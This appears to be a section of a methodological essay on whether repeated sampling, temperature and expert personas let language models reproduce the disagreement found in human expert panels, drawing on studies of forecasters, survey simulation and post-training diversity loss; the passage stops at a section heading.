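Human experts also give different answers on different days. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, a book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, use the example of two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. One judge may be harsher on average, which they call level noise. The judges may also rank the cases differently, because one is stricter with repeat offenders, for example. This is pattern noise, in many settings the largest of the three. And either judge may decide the same case differently when tired or in a hurry, which is occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book's ideas to radiation therapy, gives the sum as

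system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

with occasion noise counted as part of pattern noise. In a survey with one question, level noise and the lasting part of pattern noise both appear as stable differences, and occasion noise appears as repeat noise. For Sibony and Sunstein, all of it is unwanted, since a sentence should not depend on the judge. In a survey about an open question, the stable differences are what the researcher wants to measure.

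Occasion noise can be large even among professionals. According to an article on noise reposted by Low (2018), software developers who estimated the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, their two ratings correlated at only 0.61.

The 0.61 measures how consistently pathologists tell one biopsy from another, which is not what the intraclass correlation in the worked example measures. It can be high even if all pathologists agree. Most published figures need the same caution. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed grant reviews from four Norwegian funders and found intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review. Their groups are applications, so the figure is the share of variance that comes from differences between applications,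 and a high value would mean that reviewers agree. The remaining 71 to 82% combines stable differences between reviewers with occasion noise. Separating the two would require second reviews of the same application by the same person.

### The crowd within

Studies of the "crowd within" do collect repeated answers from the same people. In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked volunteers eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses had about 8% less squared error than the first guess when the second came immediately, and about 18% less when it came three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 611 students in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). Averaging reduced the error by about 8% immediately and 10% after three weeks, so the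 evidence that waiting adds to the benefit is mixed. Both experiments asked for a different guess, which forces people to vary their answers, so a second round meant to measure an expert's noise should not ask for one.

A much larger dataset comes from a Dutch casino chain. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a giant champagne glass, made over three years for a prize of €100,000. Many visitors guessed several times. After removing the effect of learning, they estimated that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person is as good as averaging the guesses of 1.46 to 1.57 people, and therefore worse than averaging one guess each from two people.

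In their model, a guess contains an error that everyone shares, a bias peculiar to the guesser (with variance *S*) and random noise (with variance *E*). Averaging repeated guesses from one person reduces only the noise, while averaging guesses from different people also reduces the personal bias. In the casino data, *S* was about twice *E*. If *S* is 2 and *E* is 1, a single guess has a variance of 3. The average of two guesses by the same person has a variance of 2.5, and more guesses from that person can't bring it below 2. The average of two people's guesses has a variance of 1.5. The limit of 1.46 to 1.57 people equals 1 + *E*/*S*, the reciprocal of the intraclass correlation, which was therefore roughly 0.64 to 0.68.

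This is the best available benchmark for the stable share of human answers, although casino visitors guessing at a pile of beads are very different from specialists judging a risk. It also depends on the time between guesses. Guesses that people entered together correlated at more than 0.8, and guesses several weeks apart at about 0.5. The part of the correlation that fades halved about every eight days. An expert who answers again the same afternoon will therefore appear more consistent than one who answers again a month later. The casino visitors chose their own delays, so some of this pattern may reflect who came back and when.

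### Counting answers as respondents

Model answers are easy to collect in large numbers, which can make a comparison with experts look more precise than it is. Suppose a model answers one prompt a thousand times with a standard deviation of 20, and ten experts answer once each with the same standard deviation. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from its true value, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. It is 0.6 for the model's mean and 6.3 for the experts' mean. The difference between the two means has a standard error of 6.36, and a million calls would reduce that only to 6.32, because extra calls improve only the estimate of what this model answers to this prompt. A better estimate of what experts think requires more experts.

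The same applies to personas. If Y's ten personas are treated as a sample of those the researcher might have written, the standard error of Y's mean is the square root of 240/10 + 60/100, or 5.0. Unlimited repeats would lower it to 4.9.

The other counting error is to treat a model's answers as independent evidence about the truth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources whose errors are related is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If all the answers are equally noisy and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* answers has 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* times the variance it would have if the errors were unrelated. The *k* answers are then worth

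*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.9, a hundred answers are worth 100/90.1, or about 1.1, and no number of answers is worth more than 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.65, five answers are worth 1.39 and ten are worth 1.46. In the casino data, van Dolder and van den Assem found 1.34 to 1.41 for five guesses and 1.43 to 1.49 for ten.

Separate runs of one prompt vary independently around the model's own average, but *r* can still be above zero because the runs share any error in that average. If the average is 15 points too high, all hundred answers include that 15-point error. An *r* of 0.9 means that the shared error has nine times the variance of the run-to-run noise. Estimating *r* requires many questions with known answers, because repeated runs on one open question reveal only the noise.

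### How well a small panel's spread is known

The experts' own standard deviation is an estimate too, and a poor one when the panel is small. For normally distributed answers with a measured standard deviation of *s*, the 95% interval for the true value is:

| Number of experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.62*s* to 2.45*s* |
| 30 | 0.80*s* to 1.34*s* |

If six experts' answers have a standard deviation of 20, the standard deviation in the wider group they come from could be anywhere from 12 to 49. The upper end is close to 50, the maximum on a scale from 0 to 100, which occurs when half the experts answer 0 and half answer 100. These intervals are only a rough guide because they assume normally distributed answers, which a panel split into two camps would not have.

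This uncertainty also affects the disagreement ratio. Suppose a model's spread is known exactly and equals the panel's. With six experts, the true ratio of the model's spread to the profession's could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.60. With 30 experts, the range is 0.74 to 1.26. Estimating the profession's standard deviation to within about 10% takes roughly 200 experts, more than most fields can assemble.

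A second round also gives imprecise estimates when the panel is small. If ten experts answer twice and the estimated intraclass correlation is 0.75, the 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.93. With 30 experts, it runs from about 0.54 to 0.87. Six experts are enough if the question is only how far those six people disagreed, as when a company wants to know whether a model could have replaced its own advisory board. There is then no sampling error from the choice of experts, but their answers still contain retest noise.

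## Asking the same model again, and raising the temperature

The simplest way to get thirty answers from a model is to run one prompt thirty times, and to raise the temperature if the answers are too similar. All the variation this produces is repeat noise, because the prompt stands for a single respondent. The noise could still be as wide as an expert panel's spread. We can judge how meaningful such a match would be from how temperature changes the answer probabilities.

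### What temperature does to the probabilities

If a model gives answer *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the software draws that answer with probability

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / (*p*₁^(1/*T*) + … + *p*ₖ^(1/*T*))

The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, the software takes the square roots (0.949, 0.283 and 0.141) and divides them by their sum, 1.373. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities instead.

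| | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.2% | 90% | 69% |
| B | 0.8% | 8% | 21% |
| C | 0.05% | 2% | 10% |

A is about 11 times as likely as B at a temperature of 1 and 3.4 times as likely at 2. Higher temperatures bring the ratio closer to 1 but never below it, so A is the most likely answer at every temperature. If 69% of experts choose B, 21% choose A and 10% choose C, the model's answers at a temperature of 2 are spread exactly as widely as the experts', but its most common answer is A, which only 21% of the experts choose. Raising the temperature further only brings the three answers closer to being equally likely.

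On a numerical scale, temperature also changes the average. If A, B and C are ratings of 1, 2 and 3, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the mean from 1.12 to 1.41. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes this effect in simulated opinion surveys. It also found that lowering the temperature made the models' predictions of human answers worse with every prompting method tested.

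Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense as an answer. Suppose 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 10,000 such tokens, so that each has a probability of one in a million. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability, which gives each of these tokens a weight of one in a thousand. Together they have a weight of 10, against about 1.37 for A, B and C, so the model would produce nonsense 88% of the time. These figures are invented, but the same effect probably contributed to the unusable replies that Argyle and colleagues got when they raised GPT-3's temperature. Many programs limit the problem with a setting called top-p, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability, such as 95%.

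### Temperature in a long answer

When a model writes out its reasons first, temperature affects the choice of every token, so changing it can change which answer is most common. Suppose a reply can open in three ways. Two openings, with a probability of 30% each, always lead to "yes", and a third, with 40%, always leads to "no". At a temperature of 1, the model says yes 60% of the time. At 0.25, it says yes only 39% of the time, and near zero it always says no. "Yes" loses its lead only because its probability is split between two openings, which gives no reason to expect the model's answers to move closer to the experts'.

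Mistakes also build up over a long answer. If one token in a thousand is a bad choice, 39% of 500-token answers contain at least one. If one in a hundred is bad, 99% do. The model then has to continue from the mistake. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, suggest that the uncertainty added by raising the temperature is too general. It makes a model less sure of whatever comes next, whereas the differences between people are probably specific to a task or subject.

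Many commercial models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off. They can do that on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. With reasoning on, developers also can't see the token probabilities, so a researcher can only estimate them by sampling. Users can't turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

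OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as "ignored" for Claude Sonnet 5 in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, and it says the same about Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher who asks for temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 and gets similar answers each time could therefore be misled, because the setting may never have reached the model. Researchers who run open-weight models on their own computers can still choose any temperature, and most of the experiments that vary it use such models.

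### How much repeated answers vary

The broadest measurement so far comes from cognitive science. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, converted 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning into a common format and gave them to 50 models, with ten runs per question. The questions include who deserves blame for a bad outcome and how to interpret a remark. For four models, they compared the variability of repeated answers at a temperature of 1 with the variability among the human participants:

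| Model | Share of human variability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 14% |
| Claude Opus | 10% |

The participants were not specialists, so these percentages can't be applied to an expert panel. But the same questions produced seven times as much variability in one model as in another, which suggests that the spread depends more on the model than on how much people disagree. A wider spread also didn't come with a closer match to human averages. In the text experiments, the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's was 0.51 for GPT-5.2 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.7. The 72% figure for GPT-5.2 also overstates how closely its spread resembles human disagreement, because the human figure includes stable differences between people, while the model's is entirely random variation between repeated runs.

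More runs did not help. The squared correlation for Gemma 4 was 0.49 with five runs per question and 0.48 with fifty. Asking for a stated distribution, the model's direct estimate of what share of people would give each answer, did help. In text experiments, the median distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and the human ones was 0.29 for repeated sampling and 0.11 for stated distributions, where 0 is a perfect match. Gemini could therefore predict more of the human variation than its repeated answers showed.

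In a smaller study, the repeated answers hardly varied. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, wrote 60 sentences about people's abilities, such as "Mike can bake a cake", and added "even" to half of them and "only" to the other half. Each of 108 people rated the person's ability from 1 to 5 on one of four versions of the scale. Llama 3.3 70B rated every sentence 20 times on each version at a temperature of 1, giving 4,800 ratings. People averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". The model averaged 1.41 for "even" and gave a 5 in all 2,400 of its ratings for "only".

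Brousse and Radpour then tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and the ratings stayed almost the same. The formula shows how this can happen. If a model gives one rating a probability of 99.99% and another 0.01%, a temperature of 2 only reduces the first to about 99%. Twenty runs would still return twenty identical ratings about four times in five. The model had learned which way "even" and "only" shift a judgment, but its answers contained almost none of the variation among people, even at higher temperatures.

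### Wider answers are not always closer to people's

Temperature has more effect when a model's probabilities are less concentrated. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, used 490 cue words to which 100 people had each responded with the first word that came to mind. They ran three open-weight models 100 times per cue at several temperatures. They counted the distinct answers to each cue and scored how typical the answers were by how common each one was among the human responses.

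| | Distinct answers per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B, *T* = 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B, *T* = 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *T* = 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *T* = 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, *T* = 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, *T* = 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave nearly as many different answers per cue as people did, but many were words that few or no people had given. The answers from Qwen, the largest of the three models, hardly changed with temperature. For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", while Qwen produced it in all 100 runs at a temperature of 1. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to one prototypical person who always gives the most common answer. No model at any temperature matched people on both measures.

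*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in general text generation. Raising the temperature made a model's output more random but often reduced how much of the range of realistic text it covered. A higher temperature can help in some cases. In an operations-management experiment described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the model's answers clustered on a few options while people's covered a wide range, and raising the temperature brought the two distributions closer. This is most likely to work when the model's most common answers are roughly right and the only problem is that it gives them too often.

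Even then, added noise can distort the relations between answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested whether simulated people's scores on one questionnaire correlated with their scores on another as real people's do. In all three models, raising the temperature above its default moved the correlations further from the human ones. Random noise should weaken correlations. If two answers correlate at 0.6 and noise doubles the variance of each, the correlation falls to 0.3. A simulated expert panel would then lose patterns like the linked beliefs in Field's survey.

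Murthy and colleagues tested directly whether extra variation made simulated people more distinct. They asked models which colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. Human participants had also answered twice. The gap between the variation within one person's answers and the variation between people averaged 15.82 for humans and was much smaller for every model. Changing the text before the question widened the gap about three times as much as raising the temperature did, although both effects were small.

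Adding unrelated sentences from Wikipedia to the prompt, or the same sentences with their words scrambled, made the simulated people more distinct than demographic personas did. A stable difference between the answers to two prompts can therefore come from text that describes no one and may not even make sense.

In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Two people picked at random agree on such questions about half the time, and the simulated people agreed no more often than that. Murthy and colleagues also estimated the chance that people fell into more than one group, each with its own understanding of a word. Among humans, the chance was 69% for politicians' names and 43% for animals. For most models it was very low, even though the simulated people disagreed as often as real ones.

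### Why post-training narrows the answers

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 questions from US opinion polls and recorded the probability each model gave each answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, post-trained with human feedback, typically gave one option more than 99%. They describe this in terms of entropy, a measure of spread calculated by multiplying each probability by its logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign. With base-2 logarithms, four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits. If one option has 99% and the other three share the rest, the entropy is about 0.1 bits.

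Santurkar and colleagues also applied the temperature formula to the human answers, sharpening them until each group's most common view dominated. The sharpened answers of liberals and moderates resembled those of text-davinci-003. For example, the model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, exaggerating the view of Democrats, most of whom approved of him.

If post-training only sharpened a model's probabilities, a higher temperature would undo it. One suspected cause of narrowing does work this way. Developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best solution is

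new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(reward/*β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the people making these choices tend to favour answers that a base model finds probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If that preference adds *α* × log(old probability) to the reward, the solution becomes

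new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × *e*^(other reward/*β*)

An exponent above 1 has the same effect as a temperature below 1. When *α* equals *β*, the exponent is 2, and probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% become 99.2%, 0.8% and 0.05%, as they do at a temperature of 0.5. Setting the temperature to 2 would reverse this part of the change for a one-token answer. It would only weaken the effect of the other rewards, so an answer that those rewards had made the most probable could remain so.

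The narrowing also depends on what the model learns from. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much these differed in meaning. The Think version first learned from 2.3 million worked answers produced by only two other models, while the Instruct version learned from more varied sources. Both versions then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

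| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | −62% | −38% |
| After training on pairs | −4% | −23% |
| After reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left, compared with the base model | 38% | 34% |

Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety, so post-training does not have to narrow a model this much. Telling the Think model to answer without reasoning did not restore any variety, which indicates that the loss was in the model itself. The outputs often used a wider vocabulary than before but expressed the same content, so a researcher who skimmed thirty of them could easily overestimate how many positions they contained.

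Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a set of instruction-following tasks. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on prompts about contested values. Questions that divide experts have no answer key, so the same method can't separate lost errors from lost opinions.

Post-trained models differ in how much their answers vary, though. Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of small models, where one model in each pair had extra training on human or AI preferences. The model with extra training usually showed similar or less conceptual diversity, with exceptions among the Gemma models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger post-trained models varied less than smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern in base models, and that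 more post-training examples reduced variety further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some combinations of model and dataset produce answers that are too varied. So no standard correction can turn the spread of a model's answers into the spread of human answers.

### Repeated answers as a sign of uncertainty

Repeated sampling measures how firmly a model settles on an answer to a particular prompt. Ten runs may miss a rare answer, since one with a 2% probability has only an 18% chance of appearing in ten runs, compared with 87% in a hundred. This measurement is useful for factual questions, and *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) lists several methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from differences between its answers.

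To choose an answer by self-consistency, the user has the model work through a problem several times at a temperature above zero, discards the reasoning and takes the most common final answer. If ten attempts at a sum give 42 six times, 40 twice, and 36 and 44 once each, the user takes 42. The idea is that correct attempts tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistaken attempts tend to reach different answers. The share of attempts that give the most common answer, here 60%, can also serve as a rough measure of confidence.

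The Olmo 3 experiments show why this can work. The base model solved school mathematics problems 56% of the time on a single attempt, but at least one of 16 attempts was correct on 94 to 97% of the problems. Much of the variation in its answers came from mistakes in carrying out methods it could use. If each of 11 independent attempts has a 60% chance of giving a particular answer, the majority gives that answer 75% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

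Counting matching answers is harder when they are sentences, because the same answer can take many forms. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. Suppose a user asks in which city two countries signed a treaty:

1. The model answers ten times.
2. Another model compares the answers in pairs. Two belong in the same group if each implies the other, as "Geneva" and "They signed it in Geneva" do in reply to this question.
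3. The user adds up the probability of each group or, more simply, counts its answers.
4. The user computes the entropy of the groups.

If all ten answers have different wordings but mean Geneva, the entropy of the wordings is 3.3 bits and the semantic entropy is zero. If five mean Geneva, three Vienna and two The Hague, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. Only one city can be right, so the second result is a warning that the model may be guessing.

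Suppose the question is which of three policies would most reduce a risk, and the answers again split five, three and two. The semantic entropy is still 1.5 bits, whether the model knows little about the policies or has learned from specialists who disagree about which is best. An entropy of zero is also ambiguous, because post-training may have left the model giving only one side of an ongoing dispute.

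Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's answers to the contested-values prompts had become much more alike overall, but some still contradicted one another. The researchers could not determine whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or just incoherence.

### Consistent and wrong

Neither method can detect a mistake that a model makes every time. In one of the experiments that Wu and colleagues collected, participants see an object under a cloth and choose which of two uncovered objects it is. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose the bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose the table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine. Gemini explained that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs, treating the shape of the cloth as the shape of the object. Gemini's ten answers would have a semantic entropy of zero, and a majority vote among them would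 choose the table.

Wu and colleagues selected this case because the models did so badly, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are. Another of their examples has no single right answer. Participants see the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judge whether the same unknown program is likely to produce 41. Only two of the 11 people said yes, but all three models said yes in every run because all the numbers are odd. People also considered that the program might favour numbers in the teens and thirties. At these settings, more runs would almost certainly have repeated the odd-number argument and missed the view most people took.

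## Giving the model expert personas

Repeating a prompt rarely produces a view that the prompt makes improbable, but giving the model different personas might. How closely the differences between personas resemble those between experts depends on what the model infers from each description.

### Why a persona can produce the typical answer

Suppose compliance officers put the chance of a particular cyberattack at 30% on average and malware analysts put it at 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points within each profession. In a panel with equal numbers of both, the variance between the professions is 10² = 100 and the variance within them is 15² = 225. The total variance is 325, so the standard deviation is about 18 points.

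A persona that gives only a job title carries some information about how professions differ from each other, but none about how members of the same profession differ. If the model always answers with the profession's average, the simulated panel consists of answers of 30 and 50, with a standard deviation of 10 and a disagreement ratio of 0.55. If the model exaggerates the gap and answers 22 and 58, the ratio rises to 1.00. The simulated panel then has the same spread as the real one, even though all its compliance officers give the same answer.

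Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, describe the same problem for economists. They treat a human forecast as the sum of three terms:

forecast = best forecast from all the information + bias predictable from the forecaster's characteristics + remaining bias

A list of characteristics can help a model with the second term but not with the third, which differs even between people with the same listed characteristics.

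If a model imitated compliance officers perfectly, sampling it repeatedly would in theory supply the missing variation. But post-training narrows the range of a model's answers, and so does prompting it for a best estimate.

### What 31 facts about a person determine

*Answering the persona, not the person* measured both parts for 14,000 participants from 28 countries in the European Social Survey, a large academic study of public attitudes. Each persona listed 31 facts from one participant: their country, nine details such as age, education and health, and how much they valued 21 things, such as wealth, tradition and caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other survey questions as that person. A statistical model predicted the answers to each question from the 31 facts, separately for the real people and their simulated versions.

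The table gives the averages, on a scale where the variance of the human answers is 1:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The same facts explain 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The square root of the total variance gives a rough disagreement ratio, which is 0.93 for Gemini and 0.78 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini gets close to the human level of 1 largely by exaggerating the differences between profiles, as in the invented panel of 22s and 58s. A model that always gave the average answer of people with the same profile would have a total variance of 0.192 and a ratio of only 0.44.

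Asking the model the same questions again did not restore the human variation that the personas left unexplained. GPT-5-mini answered all the questions three times for 1,000 of the personas, and the variation between runs was only 12% of that unexplained variation, or about 0.10 out of 0.81 on the table's scale.

The simulated answers correlated at 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the answers of the people the personas were based on. Predicting the average answer for each profile would have given a correlation of about 0.44, so the models also misjudged the typical answers.

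Part of the reason is that the models' answers depended heavily on whichever persona detail most resembled the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the value placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 14% in people's answers. The best predictor for people was their country. The persona alone produced more variation in each model's answers about whether children should learn obedience than the human answers had in total. It produced very little variation in answers about interest in politics, because GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of personas, compared with 33% of people.

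These questions concern social attitudes, and the prompt introduced each person as a "consumer", so the numbers won't carry over to specialists. But a model given expert personas will probably still rely on details that sound similar to the question. If the persona of an AI researcher mentions a worry about losing control of AI systems and the question is whether people can always turn them off, whoever wrote the persona has largely decided the model's answer.

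### 2,368 economists and one forecast

*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) is the largest comparison of personas with an expert panel. Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters to predict inflation, core inflation (which leaves out energy, food, alcohol and tobacco), economic growth and unemployment in the euro area. In the study, GPT-4o answered 50 of these surveys, from 2013 to mid-2025, as 2,368 personas at a temperature of 1. The human panel averaged about 56 people per survey.

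The two panels' median forecasts were about equally accurate. For surveys up to 2023, the average error for current-year inflation was 0.20 percentage points for the personas and 0.19 for the human panel. The biggest gap was for economic growth two years ahead, where the average error was 0.60 for the personas and 0.90 for the human panel. On six later surveys, held after GPT-4o's training data ended, each panel was more accurate in some comparisons.

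The spread was a different matter. For current-year inflation, the typical standard deviation was 0.030 points among the personas and 0.164 among the human forecasters. The published figures give these disagreement ratios for each variable and horizon:

| | Current year | Next year | Two years ahead | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Core inflation | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
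| Economic growth | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Unemployment | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Each ratio compares two medians across the surveys, so it may differ a little from the ratio in a typical survey. The median of the 16 ratios is 0.16. The human panel disagreed more about the distant future than about the current year in every row, while the personas disagreed less.

Rounding could hide differences of a few hundredths between the personas' forecasts. In 13 of the 16 cases, the typical gap between the personas' lower and upper quartiles was zero, so at least half of the personas gave the same number. If forecasts are rounded to a tenth of a point, the standard deviation is 0.030 when 90% of personas answer 1.8 and 10% answer 1.9.

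Rounding could not have hidden larger differences among the personas' forecasts. If the unrounded forecasts were normally distributed around a multiple of 0.1, a rounded standard deviation of 0.030 would correspond to an unrounded one of about 0.03. The rounded figure of 0.009 for long-term inflation would correspond to about 0.02, compared with 0.210 for the human forecasters. Many of the human forecasters seem to round too, since half of their quartile gaps are exactly 0.2 or 0.3 points. Rounding therefore makes the personas' agreement look more complete than it was, but explains very little of the difference in spread between the personas and the human forecasters.

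The shared briefing is a more serious problem for the comparison. Every persona received the latest economic data, the European Central Bank's most recent policy statement and the median forecasts from the previous survey. In the prompt for the first survey of 2013, the previous median for long-term inflation was 2.0%, and the bank said in its statement that it aimed for a rate below, but close to, 2%. This gave the model little reason to answer 3%. Real forecasters can read the same documents, but they also have their own data and methods. None of the personas had a model of the economy, whereas Hansen and colleagues note that most panellists in the American equivalent of this survey use quantitative models and adjust the results, often with their own subjective beliefs.

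The choice of personas also made disagreement less likely. Iadisernia and Camassa took them from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million synthetic descriptions, and kept only those that concerned Europe, engaged with monetary policy and were neutral in tone. They rejected an economist who was optimistic about American growth and a technologist who was sceptical of central banks. The remaining personas had different research interests but no stated opinions.

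Iadisernia and Camassa also ran each survey 100 times without a persona. Removing the personas changed the typical error by only 0.01 percentage points, and the two sets of errors had nearly the same distribution. However, they did not report the spread of the 100 runs within a survey, and each persona answered each survey only once. The standard deviation of 0.030 could therefore be a small but stable difference between personas, or it could be the same noise that GPT-4o produces without a persona.

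### Personas of real forecasters

Hansen and colleagues had more success with personas, at least in accuracy. They simulated the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter with around 40 participants. The bank publishes forecasts without names but thanks most participants by name on its website. The researchers collected each person's degrees, job title, employer, location and country of origin from public sources such as LinkedIn. GPT-4o mini then answered as each of them, using economic data available at the time and the previous survey's median forecasts.

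For surveys from 1999 to 2023, the simulated forecasts often had smaller errors than the human ones, especially for later quarters. To find out which inputs mattered, Hansen and colleagues removed them one at a time and recorded how much the error for real GDP (national output after inflation) increased:

| Removed from the prompt | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | 4 to 15% |
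| Current economic data | 8 to 37% |
| Previous median forecasts | 53 to 757% |

The gain of 4 to 15% is modest, but it contradicts the null result for the European survey. Differences between the studies could explain this. Hansen and colleagues described real panelists, including their names and employers, so the model may have had some information about the views of the better-known ones. The European personas were fictional and had passed a filter for neutrality. The studies also used different models and covered different economies.

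Better accuracy doesn't show whether the personas disagreed as much as the panel did, and sources differ on this. A summary on Horton's website lists the spread of forecasts as one of the properties the simulated panel reproduces. The researchers' November 2025 slides more cautiously call the two sets of forecasts qualitatively similar with quantitative differences. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, judged from the published distributions that the simulated forecasts were visibly more concentrated for most quarters and variables. Anyone citing the American study as evidence that personas recover expert disagreement should therefore first compute the ratios for each survey.

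The table also points to a trade-off between accuracy and spread. The most valuable input by far was the previous panel's median, which was the same for every persona. Shared information like this improves everyone's forecast but also gives everyone a reason to make the same one.

### Finance chiefs and their earlier answers

A persona can instead include data from an individual person. Hansen and colleagues couldn't give each persona the record of the forecaster it represented, because the published forecasts don't include names. Graham and colleagues could, because they had access to a survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) that Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve banks. The survey asks respondents to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100.

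Their study covers 6,075 answers from CFOs of public companies between 2002 and 2025. For each answer, GPT-5.4 received a profile of the person and company, could search the web for information from before the survey date, and made three separate predictions. If the CFO had taken part before, the prompt also included up to 12 of their scores from the previous three years, the average of those scores, the model's earlier predictions for that CFO, and an instruction to treat this record as a strong guide to the person's usual level and style.

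About 96% of the variance in the predictions was between survey responses, and only 4% was between the three calls. Graham and colleagues then computed a disagreement ratio for each quarter and averaged the ratios:

| | Disagreement ratio |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.75 |
| First-time respondents | 0.26 |
| Respondents with earlier answers in the prompt | 0.90 |

The 96% counts changes in the economy over 24 years as differences between responses, so a model that gave all CFOs 70 in a boom and 40 in a recession would also score highly. The figure may be a poor guide to the first-time respondents in particular. The overall figures imply a noise variance of about 11 for a single call, or nearly 4 for the average of three. The first-time respondents' disagreement ratio of 0.26 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.3 points within a quarter, or a variance of about 18. If their noise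 is the same as everyone else's, it makes up around a fifth of that small variance.

Pooling the quarters can make a panel look far more diverse than it is. When one variable predicts another in a simple regression, the ratio of their standard deviations follows from the published results:

model's standard deviation / human standard deviation = √*R*² / coefficient

*R*² is the share of the human variation that the model's scores explain. For respondents with no history, *R*² was 0.100 and the coefficient was 0.367, which gives a ratio of 0.86. Within a single quarter, the ratio was 0.26. GPT-5.4's scores for these CFOs rose and fell with the economy but differed little from one CFO to another at any given time. A comparison of disagreement therefore has to use answers from the same survey round.

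### How much of the spread was already in the prompt

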